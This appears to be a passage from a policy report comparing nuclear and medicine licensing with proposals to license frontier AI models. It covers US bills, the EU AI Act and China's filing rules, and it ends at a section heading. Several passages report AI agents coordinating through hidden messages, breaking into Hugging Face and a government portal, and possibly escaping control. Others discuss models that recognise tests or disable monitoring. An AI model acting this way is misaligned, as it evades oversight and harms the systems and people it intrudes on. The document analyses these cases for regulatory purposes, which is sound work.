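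Because the company pays beforehand, the fee could work even for a catastrophe that left no one to collect damages. Trout acknowledges that governments, too, would be unable to pay after an existential catastrophe. In the example, the company could never pay for €800 million of the expected harm from early release. A fee of that size would exceed its €700 million profit, so it would wait. But if the experts put the danger at one in 2,000, the fee would fall to €400 million and the company would go ahead. The scheme rewards experts for agreeing, but they could all be wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against a record of past catastrophes. A licensing authority has the same difficulty, but it can refuse permission outright, even to a company rich enough to pay any fee.

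### What carries over to AI

AI development has something like the moment when a reactor is loaded with fuel. A large training run needs thousands of chips and months of planning, so an authority could require permission before it starts, or before a company gives a new model access to the internet. Either rule would cover models that a company never intends to sell, which the EU may not have the power to regulate. The comparison is imperfect because a model gains dangerous abilities gradually during training and may gain more afterwards, when its developer connects it to new tools. An authority could follow the precedent of a reactor's gradual start-up by approving a small test first and allowing thousands of copies to run together only if the results were good.

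The small number of AI developers would also make them easier to supervise. The NRC supervises 94 working reactors, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Resident inspectors at these companies could have asked why AI agents at OpenAI were leaving each other messages in May 2026, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Fees could pay for the inspectors. The NRC recovers most of its $971.5 million budget from the nuclear industry, and AI companies could easily afford a fraction of that amount.

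The scientific basis for a nuclear licence is much harder to copy. Physicists understand the chain reaction well, and engineers have measured how often pumps and valves fail, so they can combine those measurements to estimate the probability of a meltdown that has never happened. There are no comparable failure rates for an AI model's safeguards. To show by testing alone that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and the result would mean little if the model recognised the tests.

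Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards would not solve the problem either, because one cause could defeat them all. A model that is good at hacking might escape its test environment, switch off the monitoring and steal credentials, much as the flood in the fault tree disabled every source of cooling. If a second copy of the model does the monitoring, it may share the first one's blind spots. An AI licence could therefore require containment, inspection and a shutdown plan, but it could not yet include a credible figure for the probability of catastrophe.

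Models also change much faster than reactors. The review of Westinghouse's changes to the AP1000 took more than four years, while Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after about four months. An authority that reviewed every new version from scratch would either halt development or start approving changes without examining them properly. The authority would therefore have to decide which changes need a new review, which is hard because a small change to a model's training can alter its behaviour in ways nobody predicted.

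## Authorisation of medicines

Governments required licences for nuclear plants before any commercial reactor had melted down, but they introduced prior approval for medicines only after people had died. The most important case began in October 1957, when the West German company Grünenthal started selling the sedative thalidomide. Anyone could buy it without a prescription, and many women took it for morning sickness. The company advertised it as completely safe, and West German law did not require the company to prove that it was.

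Thalidomide taken in early pregnancy damages the growing limbs and organs of the foetus. About 10,000 babies worldwide had such injuries, and many died in infancy. Doctors took four years to find the cause, partly because the injuries appeared only months after the mother had taken the drug. Grünenthal withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, less than two weeks after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz warned the company.

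The criminal trial of Grünenthal's staff ended in 1970 without a verdict, and the company paid 100 million marks into a fund for the victims. That money ran out in 1997, and German taxpayers have paid for most of the pensions since.

### How the United States avoided the worst

In September 1960, an American company, Richardson-Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide. Under a 1938 law, a new medicine could go on sale 60 days after the application unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, objected. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. Each time she declared the application incomplete, the 60 days started again. In early 1961 she read in a British journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked the company to show that it would not harm a foetus. The company could not, and withdrew the application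 in March 1962.

Kelsey did not foresee the injuries to babies' limbs, but she could keep thalidomide off the market because the company had to show that the drug was safe.

But the law did not stop Richardson-Merrell from testing the drug on people. The company had distributed about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, often without saying that the drug was experimental. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States, some of them to women who had obtained thalidomide abroad.

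Congress responded in October 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a medicine is effective as well as safe, and by giving the FDA control over tests on people. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the longer history. In 1906 the federal government could inspect or remove most medicines only after they had gone on sale. The 1938 law followed another disaster, in which a liquid antibiotic containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people.

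| US law | What a company had to do before selling most medicines | If officials did nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | Nothing | The medicine went on sale |
| 1938 | Submit evidence of safety | The medicine could go on sale after 60 days |
| 1962 | Submit evidence of safety and effectiveness | The medicine stayed off the market |

The AI Act most resembles the 1938 law, because a company must assess its model before release but can go ahead unless officials intervene. The 1938 law was stricter in one way, since it made companies wait before selling a drug.

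The European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, followed in January 1965 with Directive 65/65. It banned the sale of new medicines without authorisation from a national authority, which had to refuse if the applicant had not sufficiently shown that the medicine worked.

### From the first volunteer to the pharmacy

A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU needs permission at least twice, first to test it on people and then to sell it.

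| Stage | What happens | Who decides whether it goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I trial | A few dozen people, usually healthy, take small doses to see what the body tolerates | National authorities, with an ethics committee |
| Phase II trial | Up to a few hundred patients take it, to find the right dose and the first signs of benefit | The same |
| Phase III trial | Hundreds or thousands of patients take either the medicine or a comparison treatment | The same |
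| Assessment | The European Medicines Agency (EMA) weighs the benefits against the risks | EMA gives an opinion |
| Authorisation | The company receives permission to sell the medicine for stated uses | The European Commission |
| Monitoring | Doctors, patients and companies report suspected side effects | EMA advises, and the Commission can suspend or withdraw the authorisation |

Before each trial, the company must submit its plan, the results of laboratory and animal tests, and the information it will give participants. Under the standard time limits, a decision takes two to three and a half months. Only about one in ten medicines that enter phase I reaches the market, so the trials protect the public from many products.

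An authorised trial can still cause serious harm. In March 2006, six healthy men in London were given an antibody called TGN1412 within minutes of each other in an authorised first trial. All six suffered organ failure but survived. European guidelines now advise giving the first dose to one person and waiting to see its effect before treating others. OpenAI had no similar rule in July 2026, when about 1,200 of its agents found a way to work together during a test.

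After the trials, EMA has up to 210 days to assess the results. It usually sends the company a list of questions by day 120, and the time the company takes to answer does not count towards the 210 days. EMA then gives its opinion, and the Commission normally follows it within about two months. Because of the pauses, the whole process often takes more than a year.

The EU has just reformed these rules. According to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a research network for children's medicines, Regulation 2026/2648 and Directive 2026/2649 enter into force on 23 December 2026, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028. EMA says the assessment will then take 180 days instead of 210, partly because two scientific committees for human medicines will replace the present five. If a medicine takes ten years to get from its first trial to the market, the reform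 saves less than 1 per cent of that time. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments, not from the authority's decision.

Some changes will take effect sooner. Europa Press' *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica, que se aplicará en su mayoría* (2026) reports that supervised "sandboxes" will be available from 23 December for innovative products that companies could not otherwise develop or get authorised. These let officials handle products that the ordinary rules did not anticipate while still supervising them.

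### Two kinds of mistake

An authority can err by approving a harmful medicine or by delaying a good one. Suppose a new heart medicine has an 80 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives a year and a 20 per cent chance of causing 2,000 deaths a year. If it is harmful, doctors will take three years to notice. One more year of trials would show whether it is harmful.

Waiting leads to 800 deaths on average (80 per cent of 1,000) and prevents 1,200 (20 per cent of 6,000), so the authority should wait. If the chance of harm were only 10 per cent, waiting would lead to 900 deaths and prevent 600, so the authority should approve the medicine at once. It should also approve at once if the chance of harm stays at 20 per cent but better monitoring would reveal the danger within one year, because waiting would then prevent only 400 deaths. Good monitoring after sale therefore allows earlier approval.

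As with nuclear power, officials may still wait too long because the victims of delay are hard to identify. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that this had happened with medicines in the United States. He found that the number of new medicines fell by more than half after the 1962 law and that patients lost far more as a result than they gained from keeping useless drugs off the market. Critics replied that the number had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in Britain, so the law was probably only part of the cause.

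Better evidence comes from a 1992 US law under which companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the FDA accepted deadlines in return. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to medicines gained patients 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that medicines later withdrawn for safety reasons lost them at most 56,000. However, Carpenter and two colleagues (2008) found that medicines approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, though FDA officials disputed some of their data. Speeding up approval by hiring more reviewers seems fairly safe, and safer than pressing the same reviewers to meet a deadline.

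The right balance also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) compared the harm from approving an ineffective medicine with the harm from rejecting an effective one for different illnesses. US trials conventionally allow a 2.5 per cent chance that an ineffective medicine passes. They calculated that the best figure would be about 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, but between 1 and 2 per cent for prostate cancer. A single standard of proof is therefore too strict for some medicines and too lenient for others.

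The same reasoning favours a much stricter standard for an AI model that might cause a catastrophe, but AI has no equivalent of the medical records that cancer researchers get their figures from.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999, and European countries authorised it soon afterwards. Its maker, Merck, had tested it on about 5,000 people. Around 80 million people took it before Merck withdrew it worldwide in September 2004, after a trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

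The earlier trials missed Vioxx's heart risk mainly because heart attacks are common among older people and most participants took the drug for only a few months. In the 2004 trial, about 1.5 in 100 people a year had a heart attack, stroke or similar event on Vioxx, compared with 0.8 on a placebo. If 1,000 people took each treatment for three months, those rates would produce about four events on Vioxx and two on the placebo, a difference that could easily be chance. Doctors noticed the pattern of thalidomide injuries because such injuries were otherwise rare, but no doctor could tell from one patient's heart attack that Vioxx was to blame.

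In 2000 a trial with about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. Because the FDA had no power to order label changes until 2007, it spent more than a year negotiating a new warning, which appeared in April 2002. Doubt about a medicine's safety keeps it off the market before approval, but can help the company afterwards, as it does under the AI Act.

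Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck later paid $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits. Approval had not prevented this irreversible harm, but withdrawing the drug protected everyone who had not yet taken it.

### Early access in exchange for later proof

Patients with a fatal disease may not have time to wait for a full phase III trial, so the EU can grant a conditional authorisation based on less evidence. Under Article 19 of the reform's final compromise text (Council of the European Union, 2026, *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision*), the medicine must address an unmet medical need, the benefit of having it immediately must outweigh the risk from the missing data, and the company must be likely to supply that data. The authorisation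 lasts one year and comes up for renewal annually for the first three years, then every two years.

In a trial with 133 patients, those who received the cancer medicine Lartruvo lived almost a year longer than the others, and the Commission granted it a conditional authorisation in November 2016. A trial with 509 patients then found no benefit, and the Commission withdrew the authorisation in 2019. For more than two years, patients had received a treatment that did not help them, but if the first result had been right, waiting for the second trial would have shortened many lives.

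Authorising a medicine early in exchange for later proof fails if the company never supplies that proof. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of medicines that the FDA approved in 2008, most of which had ordinary approvals. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. An authorisation that expires gives a company a much stronger reason to finish its studies. For AI models, the deadlines would have to be far shorter, because many frontier models would be obsolete before a one-year authorisation ran out.

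At present most full authorisations need renewal after five years, but under Article 17 of the compromise text they will normally have no time limit. EMA can still order new safety studies, so this change is a reasonable way to save work on medicines whose composition stays the same.

### Fines as well as licences

A company with an authorisation has many duties, such as reporting serious suspected side effects within 15 days. Under existing EU rules, the Commission can fine the company up to 5 per cent of its EU turnover for breaching these duties. The Commission can also impose daily penalties of up to 2.5 per cent of the company's average daily EU turnover. It probably cannot impose daily penalties under the AI Act.

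The maximum fine for a company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU is 1.25 per cent of its worldwide turnover, less than half of the AI Act's cap. The Commission has used these powers sparingly. In 2012 it asked EMA to investigate the Swiss company Roche after British inspectors found about 80,000 reports that the company had not checked for possible side effects. The case apparently ended years later without a fine.

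The licence gives companies a stronger reason to comply. The Commission can suspend a medicine that earns billions, and the company will also need the authority's approval for its next one. Carpenter and Ezell explain that newer medicines usually earn more than older ones, partly because of patents, so even a profitable company wants a good reputation with the regulator. AI companies also depend on their next product, but under the AI Act they do not need anyone's approval to release it.

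An authorisation also does not protect a company from lawsuits or prosecution, which Article 23 of the compromise text leaves to national law. Medicines law therefore combines prior approval, monitoring, fines and liability, and each can address problems that the others do not. Fines are useful for small breaches, such as a late report, where withdrawing the medicine would harm patients more than the company.

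### An FDA for AI

Several researchers have asked whether AI models should go through a similar process. One of the most detailed proposals is *Safe before sale* (2023), written by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute. It draws on the FDA's rules for high-risk medical devices and recommends that developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products run, be required to prove safety at several approval points. Regulators would have continuous access to safety evidence, and industry fees would fund their work.

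The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies the social effects of AI, replied that this approach works best for a specific application, such as software that reads X-rays, because testers can check whether it does its job. It thought that identifying every possible harm of a foundation model in advance might be intractable. It suggested that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, might be a better guide, and that developers should at least document their models so that others can evaluate the applications.

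Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required testing combined with a veto based on the results. They list the conditions that make it work for medicines and ask whether frontier AI meets them. The table summarises their main points.

| Condition | Medicines | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|
| A clearly defined product | A registered molecule | A model that others can retrain or connect to new tools |
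| Known companies | Companies that the regulator already supervises | A few leading developers, but many firms that adapt their models |
| Tests that measure the risk | Decades of data on harms such as liver damage | No established indicators of catastrophic risk |
| Tests that officials can observe | Trials that companies must register | Internal tests that a company may not document or share |
| Development that officials can detect | Sales that depend on doctors, pharmacies and insurers | Large training runs that need detectable amounts of computing power, but smaller changes that do not |

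They concluded in 2024 that the conditions might not yet exist, but that governments could learn from lighter rules and create those conditions. Some of the conditions have improved since. The AI Office now knows who the main developers are and can demand deep access to their models, which makes testing easier to observe. There has been less progress on measuring catastrophic risk, which the two authors considered perhaps the most important obstacle.

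Another paper, *Certified Safe* (2024), accepts many of these difficulties but still calls for serious consideration of approval regulation for frontier AI. It recommends steps governments should take before applying such a system. This seems more sensible than copying the FDA at once, but it assumes there is enough time to prepare.

The history of medicines is not reassuring on that point, because the United States needed two disasters and more than half a century to get from the 1906 law to the 1962 one. Society could learn from thalidomide because the harm, though terrible, had a limit. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that learning gradually is a problem with the most severe AI risks, which might create conditions that are hard to escape.

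### How far the comparison holds

An authority approves a medicine for stated uses, and the same molecule can be acceptable for one use and disastrous for another. Thalidomide is back on sale, with strict precautions against pregnancy, because it helps patients with a bone marrow cancer. Doctors may prescribe medicines for other purposes, but they are trained professionals who are accountable for their decisions. A general-purpose model has no list of approved uses. The same model can correct an essay, write software and explain a laboratory method, and its users may include criminals looking for ways around its safeguards.

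Medical regulators already face this problem on a small scale. Their software rules are written for products with an intended medical use, but people ask general chatbots for medical advice whatever the developer intended. Regulators in the United States and Britain are responding by supervising medical AI throughout its life instead of relying on one decision before sale. An authority for frontier models would also have to supervise them throughout their life.

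Old test results also remain valid only if the product stays the same. Every tablet of a medicine contains the same substance, so a trial in Spain provides evidence about patients in Finland. But an AI model's test results can go out of date after a little more training or the addition of a new tool. Some models also behave better when they recognise a test, whereas being in a trial doesn't make a patient's liver react better to a drug.

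The biggest difference is how much the regulator can learn from a sample. By the calculation used for reactor accidents, if 3,000 patients take a medicine and none has a certain reaction, the risk is probably below one in 1,000. If the regulator then approves the medicine and a million people take it, up to about 1,000 might have the reaction. That would be serious, but the injuries would happen one by one, and doctors could notice them and stop prescribing the medicine.

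Suppose testers instead hold a million conversations with an AI model and it never gives useful help with a biological weapon. By the same calculation, the rate of such failures is probably below three in a million. If customers hold a billion conversations a day, the test result would still be consistent with up to 3,000 failures a day, and one of them might be enough for a catastrophe. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the test conversations as a random sample of real ones, whereas a determined attacker chooses questions deliberately. A trial also cannot use the catastrophe itself as an outcome, because by the time it was observed, it would be too late to prevent.

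Medicines authorities often address part of this problem by accepting a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, such as tumour size instead of survival time. AI evaluators could similarly divide novices at random into two groups, give only one access to a model, and compare how well both perform a harmless laboratory task that uses some of the same skills as making a pathogen. If the model helped a lot, an authority would have good evidence for refusing or restricting it.

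Researchers can check whether smaller tumours lead to longer lives by following thousands of patients until they die, but nobody can check in this way whether a laboratory task predicts a man-made epidemic. There is also no agreed task for measuring whether a model would escape human control. Failing a good surrogate test could therefore justify keeping a model off the market, but passing one would be much weaker evidence of safety than a successful phase III trial.

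Permission to test a medicine is easier to adapt to AI than permission to sell one, because the authority does not have to predict every effect of the product. A molecule that fails in the laboratory can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but Carpenter and Ezell note that developing an AI model creates risks of its own, since someone might steal it. They ask whether large training runs should need approval. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that a model might also escape by itself. An authority could approve the plan for a dangerous AI test much as medicines regulators approve a first trial in humans, and let the company enlarge the test in steps, as with a reactor's start-up.

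## Proposals to license frontier AI models

A law could require permission to train a model, to use it inside the company that built it, or to release it to others. Most proposals would require permission at release, as medicines law does. A training licence would come earlier, like permission to load fuel into a reactor, and would also cover models that nobody intends to sell. Some of the most prominent proposals of 2026 would require no permission, but would let a government block a model once the government could show an imminent danger.

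### Permission to train

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license models above a certain level of capability. Two papers developed the idea later that year. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and others (2023), argued that the most capable models need special rules because they can acquire dangerous abilities unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in use, and copies spread quickly. It proposed that governments set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and enforce the standards through penalties or licences. A licence might cover wide release and perhaps training, but only for the riskiest models.

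*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Bengio and others (2023), said governments should be ready to license the development of future models that might escape human control, and to halt it if worrying abilities appeared. Both papers left the pass mark and the penalties to later work.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, filled in many of these details in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He sorts models by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer whose model was strong in all three would need a national authority to approve its safety and security plan before training. Before release, the developer would have to show that the risk of major harm was below a fixed limit and that people could always switch the model off. Aguirre would ban any model trained with more than 10^27 operations, a hundred times the AI Act's threshold, until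 countries agreed to lift the ban. Developers of the most dangerous class of models would also be liable for harm even if nobody proved they had been careless.

Neither paper proposes a separate licence for using a finished model internally, and nor does Aguirre, although the summer's incidents happened during internal use. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, OpenAI has since admitted that its agents also took over a German wiki as a message board and broke into a non-public Australian government portal. A training licence could set conditions for internal use, but only if the authority knew in advance which uses to worry about.

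### Permission to release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in 2023 that AI developers register with an independent oversight agency. *Sen. Blumenthal hopes to pass AI legislation by year's end* (techyes) describes the proposal as a plan for licensing rules. Their later, narrower bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Companies that had not done so could not release their models, including by publishing the weights. The penalty for breaking this rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

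The bill does not require a model to pass any test. The department would give the developer a report on the risks, and the developer could release the model regardless of its findings. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including licensing requirements. The department would therefore build testing capacity first, and the decision on licences would wait until there was some evidence. A draft bill from Sen. Blackburn's office has sections with nearly the same titles.

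EU legislators did not add a requirement for prior approval of models when they amended the AI Act in July 2026. The Ada Lovelace Institute's plan is probably still the most complete European design for a licence.

### China's filing system

China already requires something close to prior approval. Under rules in force since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China must carry out a security assessment and file the details with the authorities if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Legally, this is a filing, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept it before they launch. The administration can also have a service suspended later.

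A technical standard from February 2024 requires the provider to test the model on at least 1,000 questions and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The forbidden content ranges from calls to overthrow the state to discrimination and breaches of copyright.

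Chinese authorities had accepted more than 300 services by the end of 2024, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders, so prior approval for AI can be fast enough for a competitive industry. But the Chinese system is quick partly because it tests for something easy to measure. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which would be far too lenient if one bad answer could help someone start an epidemic. The rules also leave out models that companies use only for research or internal work. The system was built to control political speech, and other governments might use a power to license AI for the same purpose.

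### American state laws without prior approval

California, New York and Illinois chose disclosure instead of licensing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that their laws and international approaches share a core requirement that developers write, follow and publish a safety framework.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter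 of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

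An audit of this kind checks whether a company has followed its own framework. If the framework is weak, the company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. The AI Act's duties are stronger on paper because they require the provider to reduce the risks and the Commission can restrict a model or take it off the market. However, California's duty to report on internal use is clearer than anything in the AI Act.

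### Licences for the inspectors

The US government stopped a model in June 2026 without a law designed for the purpose. President Trump had just signed an order asking developers to submit new models voluntarily for a 30-day review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI had already agreed to give officials early access, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported. The order disclaimed any mandatory licence, and Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that on paper Anthropic could release Claude Fable 5 without official approval. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the administration imposed export controls on it and Mythos 5, and Anthropic blocked both models for all users. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that the administration gave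 no public explanation.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have proposed a formal procedure in their FRONTIER Act. They introduced the bill in July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). LawAI reports that Trahan decided to support a federal bill after Anthropic announced what Mythos could do in cyberattacks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the organisations that inspect AI developers, not the models. Its heaviest duties apply to companies that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each must hire a licensed inspector with access to its unredacted records at any time. The inspector judges whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. An inspector can lose its licence if models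 it approved turn out not to meet that standard. The bill protects inspectors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes one reason for them to be careful, although few could pay for the damage anyway.

An inspector that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, without warning if there is no time to give one. This provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order needs written reasons and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court (Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026)).

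A company that disobeyed an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, or $450 million over 45 days, and wilful disobedience would be a crime. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not evade the order by renaming the model. These powers are clearer than the Commission's on urgent orders, daily penalties and internal use, the three areas where the AI Act is weakest. But the government would still have to notice the danger and prove it, and would have to do so again every three months if the model stayed dangerous.

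### The bill Anthropic circulated

In June 2026 Anthropic called for "more serious and binding regulation" of AI (Quartz, 2026). It also wanted governments to be able to block dangerous releases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress.

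The draft would let the Department of Commerce ask a federal court to block a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Developers would hire and could pay outside evaluators, who would only have to register, but the fee could not depend on the result. Evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, as in the FRONTIER Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

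Safety advocates objected to nearly every step. Charlie Bullock of LawAI said evaluators without licences would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, pointed out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not mention the harm from failing to block it. The draft would also override much of the three state laws without letting the department set its own standards. Hashim did praise its rules on security, failed containment and AI that automates AI research.

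Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over dangerous workplaces, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He also promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas some mistakes with frontier AI are permanent. He thinks a government should take a dangerous model down before arguing about it.

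Anthropic has good reason to fear abuse, given what happened to Fable 5. But a court that reviews an order within days of its taking effect can give a company most of the protection of prior court approval. If the court must approve the order first, the model stays available during the case, and anyone can copy published weights within a few days. The word "imminent" is a problem in both bills because the irreversible step might be publication this week, while the attack it makes possible is still a year away.

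| Proposal or law | Step and trigger | Who must show what | Who decides | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Training and release of highly autonomous, general and intelligent models | The developer: a sound plan before training, a limited risk before release | National authorities | Prohibition and strict liability |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Release, above 10^26 operations | The developer: that it took part in testing | Department of Energy runs the tests | At least $1 million a day |
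| China | Launch of a public service | The provider: that the service passes a content assessment | Cyberspace Administration | Suspension and other penalties |
| FRONTIER Act | No permission needed | The government: an imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce, then the courts | Up to $10 million per violation per day |
| Anthropic's draft | No permission needed | The government: a foreseeable and imminent catastrophic risk | A federal court | Court order |

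### The case for a licence

Supporters of licensing argue that developers should have to show that a model is safe enough, rather than the public having to show that it is not, because developers create the risk, profit from it and know most about it. They also want an independent party to decide before any irreversible step, since a decision afterwards would come too late. They add that society already treats aircraft, nuclear reactors and medicines this way, although none of these could threaten everyone at once.

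The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $10 billion but might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Releasing it is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 per cent. But the tests are crude, and the evaluators can say only that the chance is either 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent. Under a licensing regime, the developer must show that the chance is below 1 per cent, which it cannot do, so the model stays off the market. The same model goes on sale if the government must prove that the chance is above 1 per cent before it can block the release.

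The better result depends on how likely each figure is. If both are equally likely, the average chance of catastrophe is 2.55 per cent and the expected loss is $25.5 billion, so refusing is right. If the lower figure is nine times as likely as the higher, the average is 0.59 per cent and the expected loss is $5.9 billion, so the model should be released. A strict burden of proof on either side therefore leads to some wrong decisions. The FRONTIER Act's test for inspectors, which compares benefits with risks, is better than either, but the bill does not make passing it a condition of release.

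The example also assumes that the worst possible loss is $1 trillion. As the possible loss grows, society should accept a smaller probability of it, until no available test can show that a model's risk is low enough. For the very worst harms, there is therefore a strong case for putting the burden of proof on the developer, but also a strong objection that no developer could meet it.

### The objections

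In June 2026 the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* used the dispute over Fable 5 to argue that nobody has a neutral way to settle whether a model is too dangerous to sell. Anthropic said that rival models could do the same things and that the government had shown it almost no evidence. A licensing authority would face this problem with every application. It might refuse them all, or approve models after tests that mean little and give the public false confidence. Supporters of licensing can reply that an authority does not need to know the probability of catastrophe to check that a company has secured the weights, contained its tests and let outsiders look for dangerous abilities. They can also say that a court needs the same missing science to find that a catastrophic risk is imminent. These are good arguments for licences that set minimum conditions, but not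 for licences that claim to certify a model as safe.

Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* warns that licences would protect the largest firms. The group says Altman could easily support them because OpenAI was already established and had billions to spend, while a start-up would have a reason to stay small. High thresholds address much of this concern. The Commission estimated that training a model at the AI Act's threshold costs tens of millions of euros, so training one at the American threshold, which is ten times higher, probably costs hundreds of millions. A start-up with that much money can afford to apply for a licence. It is harder to prevent officials from becoming dependent on the companies they supervise, as the collusion between TEPCO and its regulator showed. Publishing decisions and using reviewers from outside the industry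 would help, but only a few companies have the expertise that the authority needs.

OpenAI no longer makes licences central to its proposals. One of the three main ideas in its June 2026 plan for federal rules was to write recent and pending state laws into federal law (Khan, 2026).

Delay also harms people, as it does with medicines, and a cautious authority might make a useful model wait for years. The best reply is that an authority could allow limited access at once and keep the full review for general release, so that hospitals and security teams benefit first. Anthropic itself released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026. Limited access would reduce the harm from delay but not remove it, because some of the most useful applications come from people nobody would have thought to select.

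Open-weight models are harder to license. A developer that publishes weights gives up control of the model, so it could never promise the safeguards that an authority would expect from a company running its own servers. A strict licence might therefore amount to a ban. Universities and small firms would lose models that they can study, adapt and run without depending on a few American companies. Supporters of licensing reply that an authority should decide before publication because publication is irreversible, and that a licence would affect only new models above the threshold. But if a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model three months later, the ban will have delayed access by only three months. That can still be useful if people fix the software that the model can attack in the meantime. The delay helps much less against biological weapons, because defences against them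 take years to build.

Critics also warn that, given the same foreign competition, licensing would drive development abroad. The seriousness of this risk depends on whether the licence covers release or training. A company that moved its laboratory from Paris to Dubai would still need a release licence to sell in the EU. A training licence would apply where the computers are, so a company could avoid it by training elsewhere. It would work well only if countries agreed on it or controlled the supply of chips. LawAI reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all called for slower development, which makes such an agreement less far-fetched than it was. But the same leaders might not accept a rule that slowed only their own company.

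In the United States, critics also call licensing a form of censorship. Mowshowitz reports in *RTFB* that Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the Center for AI Policy's model bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Whether releasing a model counts as speech is for American courts to decide, but the fear that a government might use licences against companies it dislikes applies everywhere. Still, the Fable 5 episode suggests that governments will stop models whether or not a licensing law exists. A law that requires written reasons, fixed deadlines and review by a judge would protect a developer better than an unexplained export control.

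### Designs between a licence and a fine

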